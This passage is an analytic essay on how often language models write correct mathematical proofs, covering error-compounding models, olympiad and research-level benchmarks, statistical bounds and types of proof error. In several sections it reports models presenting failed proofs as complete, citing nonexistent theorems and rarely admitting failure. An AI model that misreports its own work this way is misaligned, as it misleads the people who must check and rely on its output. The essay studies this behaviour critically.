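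Dependence does matter if someone estimates e by counting all the errors in a set of texts, because errors may cluster. At one error per thousand tokens, a 5,000-token text contains five errors on average. If errors always came in runs of ten, there would be one run for every two texts on average, and about 61% of texts would contain no errors.

Sinha and colleagues found this kind of clustering. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total, a task that requires no planning. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The researchers then changed the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Models made new mistakes at turn 100 more often when their history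 contained more wrong totals, and larger models were no less prone to this.

The same experiment gives evidence on whether the error rate stays constant. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone raised their error rate. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect over 100 turns if their history was correct.

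Some tokens in a text are also much harder than others. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. After the first move, each point follows from the one before. The first move requires looking ahead to the goal, and the models failed to learn it under ordinary next-token training. Proofs have tokens like this too. In the proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1, the writer has to know how the argument will end to choose the number N, and much of the rest is routine. A model that cannot choose N will fail even if the proof is short.

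Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a replacement for LeCun's formula on this unevenness. Citing earlier measurements, they hold that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context. They give these k key tokens one error rate and the remaining tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make a long text more likely to be correct. If 10% of tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, and the other tokens have no errors, the average rate is still 0.001 and a 5,000-token text is still correct with probability 0.007. The improvement comes from also assuming that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text length, n. Suppose a 600-token text has 60 key tokens and k grows with the square root of n. A 5,000-token text then has about 173 key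 tokens and is correct with probability 0.18.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two rates together on one benchmark. The assumption may hold for an essay that makes its main claims early and then elaborates. It is less plausible for proofs, because a proof with twice as many inferences has roughly twice as many places where it can go wrong.

### Getting back on track

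Many differences between a generated proof and a reference proof are harmless. A proof can begin with "suppose" or "assume", and can name its primes p or q. LeCun's inner tree contains every correct answer, so e must be far smaller than the rate at which a model's tokens differ from those of a reference proof. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this precise with a measure of distance between texts in which a paraphrase is at distance zero from the original. An error counts only when the meaning of what the model has already written prevents it from getting back to the target.

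Majumdar nevertheless derives a decay that is exponential or faster. A later version of the paper, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), states that its decay analysis assumes continuing two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. Because the analysis assumes that recovery is impossible, the theorem is not evidence that recovery doesn't happen.

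A model can write that line 3 of a proof was wrong and continue from line 2, as reasoning models do in their scratch work. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes an early error as something the model itself cannot roll back, which is true in the sense that the sampler never deletes a token. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* considers this ability to correct errors a complete refutation of LeCun's formula, since the probability of a wrong answer can then fall after rising, while the formula only allows it to rise.

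The counter-reply comes from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn a task by copying an expert. If a driving program is trained on recordings of a good driver, its examples only show the car in the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, the recordings don't cover its situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Next-token training is the same kind of imitation. The supporter quoted in *Contra LeCun* gives the example of a model writing in a chess commentary that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Published commentaries seldom contain this mistake, so the model has little to copy from and carries on as if the queen were gone.

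*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains how errors accumulate when a learner cannot recover from its first mistake. If the chance of a first error at each step is ε, that error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and every later step is also wrong. For small ε, the expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. At ε = 0.001, it is about 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for a learner that recovers immediately.

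A standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that quadratic dependence on length can be avoided even without DAgger. With the loss function that language models use, the number of expert examples needed for a given performance can be independent of length. The paper's main guarantees require that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which is unlikely for a model of all human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) drops that condition and shows that error amplification can still be avoided in principle, but that there is a limit to how far any efficient training method can reduce it.

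The objection is strongest against models trained only by imitation. Training by reward uses text the model wrote itself, including its mistakes, so the model gets practice in situations that textbooks don't show. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. They suggest that reward training may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their scratch work never referred to the earlier answers. The second explanation would be less encouraging for proofs, where later steps have to use earlier ones.

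### A model with recovery

We can put slips and recoveries into one calculation. Suppose that at each token the text is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it slips with probability a. If it is off track, it recovers with probability b. In the long run, slips and recoveries must balance. If s is the share of time on track, then s × a = (1 − s) × b, which gives

s = b/(a + b).

The length does not appear. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, a text that slips takes 100 tokens on average to recover, and it is on track 91% of the time. The exact probability of being on track after t tokens, starting on track, is

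b/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × (1 − a − b)ᵗ.

The second term shrinks quickly, so the result is 0.91 after both 600 and 5,000 tokens. Setting b to zero gives (1 − a)ᵗ, which is LeCun's formula.

Miranda proposes fitting a two-state model like this one to data on success and length, to see whether it fits models that work with a proof checker better than LeCun's formula does. He has not yet reported results. Also, b may not be constant, because a model that makes more mistakes after seeing its own mistakes probably recovers less easily the longer it has been off track. And the model may never notice some kinds of error. If these made up one error in a hundred, exponential decay would return, at roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

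### Searching for a proof and writing it down

Being on track at the end is enough for some tasks. While a model is searching for a proof, a dead end only wastes time. In the finished proof, however, every step that the conclusion depends on must be right. In the example above, the chance that a 5,000-token text never goes off track is 0.007, even though the text is on track 91% of the time.

Suppose one of those slips is the sentence "Therefore P is prime", with no assumption in the proof to justify it. If the next paragraph replaces it with a correct argument, the proof is untidy but sound. But if the rest of the proof relies on it, correct steps afterwards can't repair the proof. An error that nothing depends on, like the first line of ChatGPT's third verse proof, does less harm.

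Scratch work reduces the number of errors that reach the final proof. Suppose a model drafts with an error rate of 0.001 per token, then fixes nine in ten of those errors without adding new ones. The final text has an error rate of 0.0001 per token, and a 5,000-token proof is correct with probability 0.61 instead of 0.007. Longer proofs still fail more often, but a proof can be ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

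### The SCOPE experiment

In an experiment from October 2026, a language model wrote out long proofs with no chance to revise them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters, to write proofs for the proof checker Lean, and tested it on 218 problems from their own problem generators. Of these, 181 require proving that a polynomial never falls below a given value by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 4x + 7 = (x − 2)² + 3, so x² − 4x + 7 is never less than 3. The test problems have more variables and need more squares.

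Lean accepted none of the 218 proofs, mostly because the model usually got the numbers wrong. On the sum-of-squares problems in the test, it reproduced only 9% of the numbers correctly, and at that rate a proof with just three numbers would fail more than 99.9% of the time. The model's token accuracy was 0.9637, which under LeCun's formula gives a 100-token text only a 2% chance of being entirely right. But Zhou and Li measured that accuracy on 48 examples that resembled the training data, rather than on the test problems.

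A smaller control set illustrates compounding more fairly. There the model got about 79% of the numbers right, and each proof contained 14.9 of them on average. If every number has to be right and the errors are independent, the expected pass rate is 0.79 to the power 14.9, or about 3%. One proof in 20 passed, which is consistent with this prediction but also with many others.

Zhou and Li also tested the product rule without the model. They took 2,617 correct proofs, replaced numbers in them at random, and checked samples of the damaged proofs in Lean. The overall pass rate was 55.8%, against a predicted 53.0%. The small excess came from numbers whose exact value didn't matter, such as a positive multiplier that could take some other positive value. This is good evidence that nearly every number in these proofs matters. The test can't show that a language model's errors are independent,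 because Zhou and Li introduced these errors independently.

The model failed largely in writing the proofs out. For 117 of the 218 problems, it had picked exactly the right sequence of steps. Zhou and Li then built SCOPE, a system in which the model only chooses steps while ordinary programs do the arithmetic and write the Lean text. SCOPE proved 117 problems, and 191 once the model could see the latest result of each calculation before choosing its next step.

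It is unclear how far this carries over to the models people use for mathematics. SmolLM2 is tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in the running-total experiment, has about 5,000 times as many parameters. Zhou and Li also ran two specialised provers with 7 billion parameters, once per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 18 of the 218 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved none. The newer prover also scored zero on 500 problems close to the kind it was built for, so it is hard to rule out explanations such as heavy compression or a mismatch in the set-up. Zhou and Li tested no frontier model, and they warn that their conclusions do not transfer directly beyond their three families of problems.

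### What follows for proofs

LeCun's formula implies that if uncorrected errors reach the finished text at a fixed rate, long enough proofs will almost always be wrong. To write proofs ten times as long with the same chance of being correct, a model has to cut that rate to about a tenth. The formula does not determine what the rate is or how low training and revision can push it.

In the Euclid results, Opus 4.6 got 1.9% of its proofs wrong. If those proofs averaged 600 tokens, which is only a guess, it made roughly one uncorrected error per 31,000 tokens. At that rate, about 85% of 5,000-token proofs would be correct, but only about 20% of 50,000-token proofs. High scores on olympiad problems are also evidence against an error rate near one per thousand tokens.

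The formula also describes a single pass with no outside check. If a proof has ten lemmas and the model gets each one right half the time, it would get all ten right in about one attempt in 1,024. If a reliable checker examined each lemma as it was written, and the model redid only the ones that failed, it would need 20 lemma attempts on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point about programs that verify and backtrack, arguing that a model can be accurate at each step and still fail over a long text, and that checking along the way can recover much of that accuracy.

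## How often complete proofs are correct

Error rates per token are hard to measure directly, but anyone who can grade proofs can count how many are correct. Grading takes experts a long time, so most published counts cover only six or ten problems. They also differ in who graded the proofs and in whether a proof with a small, repairable error counted as correct.

### The USA Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and 2026

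The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a contest for school students. It has six problems, each requiring a proof and worth 7 points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to several reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, too early for the models to have seen solutions in training. Each model made four attempts at each problem. Four graders marked the proofs, with two assigned to each problem. All four had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

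Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. No other model available before the contest reached 5%. Petrov and colleagues later added models released after the contest, and the best of these, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%. These later models could have been trained on solutions posted online, and the grading of all four leading models was not fully anonymous.

The percentages are shares of points, so 25% does not mean that a quarter of the proofs were correct. The average scores by problem (rounded, so rows may not add up exactly) show how unevenly the points fell:

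| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems together | Total out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Of the other seven models' 168 attempts, only one (0.6%) earned full marks, a Grok 3 proof of problem 1. The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, so readers had little warning of the failures. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

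*MathArena* (2025), an evaluation by largely the same research group, found that models still scored below 40% on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 reportedly scored about 95% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%. These scores come from MathArena, by then a website that regularly tested new models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A jury of three language models graded the proofs, and team members then reviewed every solution by hand, with a lighter procedure for two of the problems. The human review matters because the model graders that Petrov and colleagues tried in 2025 inflated some scores many times over. The problems and the grading method both changed between 2025 and 2026, but the rise from 25% to 95% is too large for either change to explain.

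Dekoninck and colleagues also arranged for the official juries of two university-level contests, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, to grade model submissions in 2025. The group has since retired all its competition tests, because the best models scored close to the maximum and because solutions to past contests may leak into training data.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad in 2026

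The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has the same format as the USAMO, took place on 15 and 16 July. Eight days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a perfect score. The model's training data ended in May, so it could not have included the problems.

Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, without tools and with a limit of 256,000 tokens per solution. A model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Three models then graded every proof separately: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and all 24 proofs met that standard. Human experts also graded the first solution to each problem, a choice Anthropic had specified beforehand, and gave all six full marks.

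Requiring all three judges to agree makes them less likely to accept an incorrect proof, but it helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Two of the judges came from the same developer as the model they were judging. The experts agreed with the panel on all six proofs they saw, and no person is reported to have graded the other 18.

One of the 24 solutions was a replacement. The original attempt ran out of tokens, so Anthropic sampled another with the model set to think less. That is reasonable for measuring what the model can prove, but someone who asked only once would have had no finished proof. Counting that attempt as a failure makes the result 23 of 24.

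Headlines about gold medals are less informative than these counts. The 2026 cutoff for gold was 29 points, which a contestant can reach with four complete proofs and one point for partial progress on another problem. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-tool company Cline, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared the cutoff with 30 points but lost 12, almost the value of two problems.

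### First Proof

Olympiad problems have solutions that a strong student can find in a few hours. The First Proof project, run by a group of research mathematicians, instead uses questions that came up in its contributors' own work. The contributors have proved the answers but not yet published them.

The first round, in February 2026, gives no success rate. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers posted ten lemmas online and gave AI companies and the public a week to try them. They didn't formally grade the answers or check how much human help the systems received.

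For the June round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran all the tests themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt per problem and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Each system had one try at ten problems and 24 hours to finish. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised answers, with two or three assigned to each. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

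The editors gave each submission one of four verdicts:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes, so 17 of 39 submissions (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. But "minor revisions" covered both correct proofs that only lacked proper citations and proofs with a real error or gap that, in the referee's judgment, any expert could fix without anyone needing to check the fix. A stricter definition of correctness would therefore give between 5 and 17 correct proofs out of 39.

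Technical faults make the systems harder to compare. ProofCouncil has only nine entries in the table because a fault in OpenAI's service left it without an answer to problem 6, so its score is six out of nine or six out of ten, depending on whether problem 6 is counted. The organisers thought it would probably have passed that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly relied on, did. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* accordingly gave the best result as "six or seven". Timeouts corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

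The experts did not always agree. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, on matroid theory (an area of geometry and combinatorics), relied on a claim that it attributed to the literature. One of its citations proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but concluded that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the submission needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it. Either verdict counts as a failure, so the dispute did not change the score, but it shows that referees can differ on how much missing work makes a gap fatal.

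Most of the 22 failed submissions contained no admission of failure. The editors' summaries mention an admission in only about five submissions, and one of those still read like a complete solution. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it cited from an earlier paper, which was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Its answer to problem 5 was presented as a complete proof but misquoted a known result at the decisive step. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint this error. The prompt may have discouraged admissions of failure, since it told the model not to return until it had a complete proof.

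Newer models seem less likely to claim a proof they don't have. BrokenArXiv, a test run by Dekoninck and colleagues, asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it. Declining to prove a false statement is a different skill from finding a gap in one's own proof of a true theorem, and most of the June failures came from missing such gaps.

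First Proof began to penalise overconfidence in its third round, in October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that wrong proofs could receive negative marks for correctness, while blank answers and openly partial ones received zero. Marks ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its referees' marks averaged at least 0.5. ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, the harness MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none.

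*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing on five of the problems. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Its success rate is therefore 30% per problem but 60% per proof, and the second number matters more to a reader who has to check the output. First Proof (2026) reports that every submission from Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

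According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil and MerLean both use GPT-6 Astra among their base models, but one did better than Astra alone and the other did worse. The score therefore depends on the whole set-up, not only the model. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36.

Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model scored higher in October than in June. The two rounds had different problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of 8, and different marking rules, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling them into one success rate. The June problems were also harder than randomly chosen research problems would be. The organisers had tried them on several models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten used in the test.

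### Formal proofs and open problems

Some tests avoid the grading problem by asking for a formal proof in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with 53 results from recent papers, chosen because their proofs looked feasible to formalise. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol 36%. These scores are not directly comparable with scores for prose proofs, because a model that can prove a result in prose may still fail to prove it in Lean.

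On problems that no human had solved, success rates have been much lower:

| Problems | System | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Lean proof agent, May 2026 | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| Conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences | The same agent | 44 of 492 (9%) |
| Erdős problems selected for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, with Lean | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Major open problems in many fields | OpenAI model, October 2026 | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) |

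The first two rows come from Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, and the third from Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models $300 per problem, and the four not shown in the third row resolved nothing. The fourth row, from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, includes partial results. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%.

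These low rates don't cast doubt on the proofs that Lean accepted. But publication alone doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Within days of releasing its 372 results, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others. Those 17 make up 4.6% of the proofs it chose to publish, so the figure reflects how OpenAI selected and checked proofs as much as how often the model succeeds.

Adamczewski and Bloom took on a fixed list of problems because announcements usually don't say how many problems were attempted. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." If a company solves one famous problem but doesn't disclose how many it tried, it has shown that its model can succeed, but nobody can calculate the success rate.

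### What a run of successes supports

A perfect score on a small test is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Suppose that a model fails each attempt with probability q and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it gets n attempts right in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

To find the largest q that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance equal to 5% and solve for q. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so the answer is

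q ≈ 3/n.

This is known as the rule of three. For the 24 IMO proofs by Claude Opus 5, it gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the failure rate, close to the exact figure of 11.7%. A model that fails more than about 12% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. The true failure rate may well be far lower, but 24 proofs are too few to establish that.

By the same rule, it takes about 300 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. A single failure raises the second number to about 4,700. Applying the exact version of this calculation to the results so far gives the lowest success rate that each of them leaves plausible:

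| Result | Correct | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on IMO 2026, model panel | 24 of 24 | 88% |
| The same, counting the unfinished attempt | 23 of 24 | 82% |
| The same, proofs that human experts graded | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, October | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, First Proof, June | 5 of 10 | 22% |
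| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on Euclid's *Elements* | 930 of 930 | 99.7% |

The last row shows how much a larger test can establish, though only for elementary theorems, and only if the model judge in that experiment missed no errors. Ten problems are also too few to rank systems that perform at a similar level. If ProofCouncil solved the seven problems that GPT-6 Astra did and two more, the systems differ on only two problems. Even if they were equally good, the same system would come out ahead on both of those problems half the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between either of them and Humanize, which solved none.

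### Why four attempts at six problems are not 24 problems

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but four attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence about problems in general. In the extreme case, a model either always solves a given problem or always fails, so attempts after the first add no information. The IMO result would then amount to six successes, and a model unable to solve 39% of such problems would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

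Real models fall somewhere in between. A standard formula from survey statistics handles this by converting n attempts, m per problem, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 in the all-or-nothing case. For the 24 IMO proofs, with m = 4, the formula gives roughly these limits:

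| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12% |
| 0.14 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The 2025 USAMO results are close to the bottom row. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on all four attempts at problem 1 and no marks on any attempt at problems 2, 3 and 5. Petrov and colleagues noticed that models often tried the same wrong strategy on every attempt.

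The value 0.14 comes from the Euclid experiment, where Claude Opus 4.6, in three runs, failed twice on four propositions and once on eighteen. If those 26 failures had been independent, the expected number of propositions with two failures would have been about 0.5, so some propositions were harder for the model than others. Opus 5's perfect score on the IMO test leaves no failures from which to estimate ρ, so we can't tell from that test which row applies to it.

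More attempts at the same six problems would not remove this limit. A thousand proofs of each would measure the success rate very precisely, but only on six problems that a committee chose for one contest. Sixty different problems with one attempt each would give better evidence about olympiad problems in general, but neither test would give much evidence about proving a lemma in someone's research.

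### An average over problems and the rate on one theorem

People who ask a model for a proof usually have one particular theorem in mind, but benchmarks report an average over many. An average of 70% could mean that the model proves every theorem 70% of the time, or that it always proves 70% of the theorems and never proves the rest. One attempt per problem, as in First Proof, is not enough to distinguish these cases. The difference matters to users because asking again after a failed attempt is useful in the first case and pointless in the second.

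An average score shows even less about how often a model's proofs are fully correct. GPT-5.4's 95% on the USAMO is about 40 points out of 42. The model may have lost two points on the same problem in every attempt, in which case it never wrote a complete proof for that problem. Or it may have written perfect proofs most of the time and failed badly once or twice.

It is also hard to predict which theorems a model will prove. Before seeing any answers, the contributors to the June round of First Proof wrote down how hard they thought their problems were. The two mathematicians who contributed problem 6 had spent four to five months on the work that led to it, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. The contributors of problem 8 called theirs an "interesting technical proposition" and gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40% to 50% chance of a clear and correct verification,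 but none of the four systems passed. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had worked on a closely related conjecture for about four years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the proof he had already published. A theorem may therefore be easier for a model than its difficulty for people suggests if a closely related result has already been published.

The only direct way to measure reliability on one theorem is to draw many attempts at it and grade them all. Opus 5 got four correct attempts out of four on each IMO problem, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% on any one problem. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability would take about 300 attempts, all correct. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost roughly $12 per problem in the June round, so 300 attempts at a research question would cost about $3,500, and experts would have to read every one.

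## The kinds of mistake found in wrong proofs

A success rate counts every wrong proof as a failure, whether it needs one more sentence or a new idea. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test with 245 university-level proof problems, separates recoverable errors from fatal ones. A small correction or an added justification would fix a recoverable error without changing the main strategy. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, so the proof doesn't establish its conclusion.

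The paper's printed example is a model's proof that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. The proof defines a vector pointing to the right of the curve and then uses a formula meant for one pointing left, a sign error that can be fixed. It then shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal gap. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, since any other positive integer n is smaller than n² and so cannot be the largest, leaving only 1.

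### Seven types of mistake

A proof *assumes its conclusion* if one of its steps relies on the theorem being proved. An example is "Let p be any prime. The next prime after p is larger than p. So there is no largest prime." The second sentence assumes that a prime larger than p exists, which is what the proof is supposed to show, and without this assumption no argument is left.

*Generalising from cases* can lead to a false conclusion even after many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1681 = 41². Sometimes, though, a list of cases is nearly a proof. The numbers n³ − n for n = 1 to 6 are 0, 6, 24, 60, 120 and 210, all multiples of 6. A proof for every integer n only needs the added explanation that the remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, so these six cases cover all the possibilities.

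*A missing case* may also be fatal or repairable. Suppose a writer claims that p, p + 2 and p + 4 are never all prime, because one of them is always a multiple of 3. This misses the case where that multiple is 3 itself, and the claim is false because 3, 5 and 7 are all prime. Now suppose a proof that n² + n is always even treats only even n. One more line completes it, since if n is odd then n² is also odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even.

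*A false lemma stated as known* is often a true one with a condition dropped. To prove that √12 is irrational, a writer might adapt the proof for √2 and suppose that a² = 12b², where a and b have no common factor above 1. The writer then notes that 12 divides a², "so, as is well known, 12 divides a". This rule holds for primes but fails for 12, which divides 6² but not 6. The same false rule would also prove that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. Using the prime factor 3 in place of 12 repairs the proof for √12.

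*An invented citation* credits a source with a result it doesn't contain. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes might cite Chebyshev for the claim that there is always a prime between n² and (n + 1)². That claim is Legendre's conjecture, which Chebyshev never proved. He did prove that there is a prime between n and 2n for every n above 1, and citing that theorem instead repairs the proof. But the error was fatal in First Proof's June round, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem that covered nearly the whole problem.

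A step called *obvious* may be the hardest part of the proof. For example, every integer above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. A flawed proof of this theorem reads, "Keep splitting the number until only primes are left. Obviously, it makes no difference how we split it." The first sentence shows that a factorisation exists, but the second asserts without proof that there is only one. The corresponding claim is false among the even numbers alone, because 60 is both 2·30 and 6·10, and none of those four factors is a product of two even numbers. The step is true for ordinary integers, but a reader who fills the gap has supplied the proof. The gap invalidates this proof, although a proof of something else could acceptably cite the known result with the same sentence.

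Finally, a text may *prove a weaker or different statement*. For example, a writer might be asked to show that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3. The writer notes that there are infinitely many odd primes, each of the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3, and concludes that at least one form occurs infinitely often. Every step is correct, but the proof fails because it doesn't show that 4k + 3 does.

### The Litmus Test study

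Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, counted such mistakes on a larger scale. They gave ten reasoning models one attempt at each of 200 proof problems: 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 from undergraduate courses. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each proof was correct and recorded which of ten types of error it contained, with several allowed per proof. People also graded 240 of the proofs, and their verdicts correlated with Gemini's at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

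The best model, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.5% right. OpenAI's o1 and the January version of DeepSeek-R1 got 14%. The average was 29%, which left about 1,400 wrong proofs to classify. Four types dominated in all ten models:

- *Logical violation*: a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra. An example is concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this would make 1 less than −3.
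- *Hidden assumption*: the proof uses a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions.
- *Vague argument*: the proof relies on intuition, a picture or the word "obvious".
- *Incomplete proof*: an essential part is missing, such as one direction of an "if and only if".

Circular reasoning, generalising from a few cases and missing a case were comparatively rare. On harder problems, the shares of logical violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs rose, while hidden assumptions became slightly less common.

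The reported share of incomplete proofs is probably too high, because the judge sometimes marked a proof as incomplete for citing an unfamiliar theorem without proving it, even when the citation was correct. Scores also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 did the grading, o1's score rose from 14% to 31%.

Telling the models how to avoid mistakes hardly helped. Guo and colleagues asked three models to check each step of a draft for logical errors, avoid appeals to intuition and prove any non-trivial theorem they used. Doubao-1.5 improved from 24.5% to 29%, o4-mini from 21% to 23.5%, and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 from 37% to 37.5%. With 200 problems and one attempt at each, chance could explain these differences.

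### Which errors became rarer

Calculation slips and unfinished arguments were uncommon in a strong model by mid-2026. Kong and colleagues classified the failures of GPT-5.5 and a much weaker open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on the same 245 problems, with one type per failed proof:

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about whether the statement is true, or which way to argue | 27 | 36 |
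| Misread problem | 14 | 12 |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 16 |
| Theorem applied where it doesn't hold | 2 | 1 |
| Unjustified logical leap | 13 | 41 |
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 11 |
| False mathematical claim | 8 | 18 |
| Calculation error | 1 | 11 |
| Incomplete argument | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| All failures | 94 | 177 |

GPT-5.5 made about a third as many unjustified leaps as the weaker model, but it misread the problem slightly more often. Its most common failure was to misjudge what it should be proving. In Kong and colleagues' example of this failure, a model declared a true proposition false and tried to construct a counterexample, even though the proposition followed from a standard theorem.

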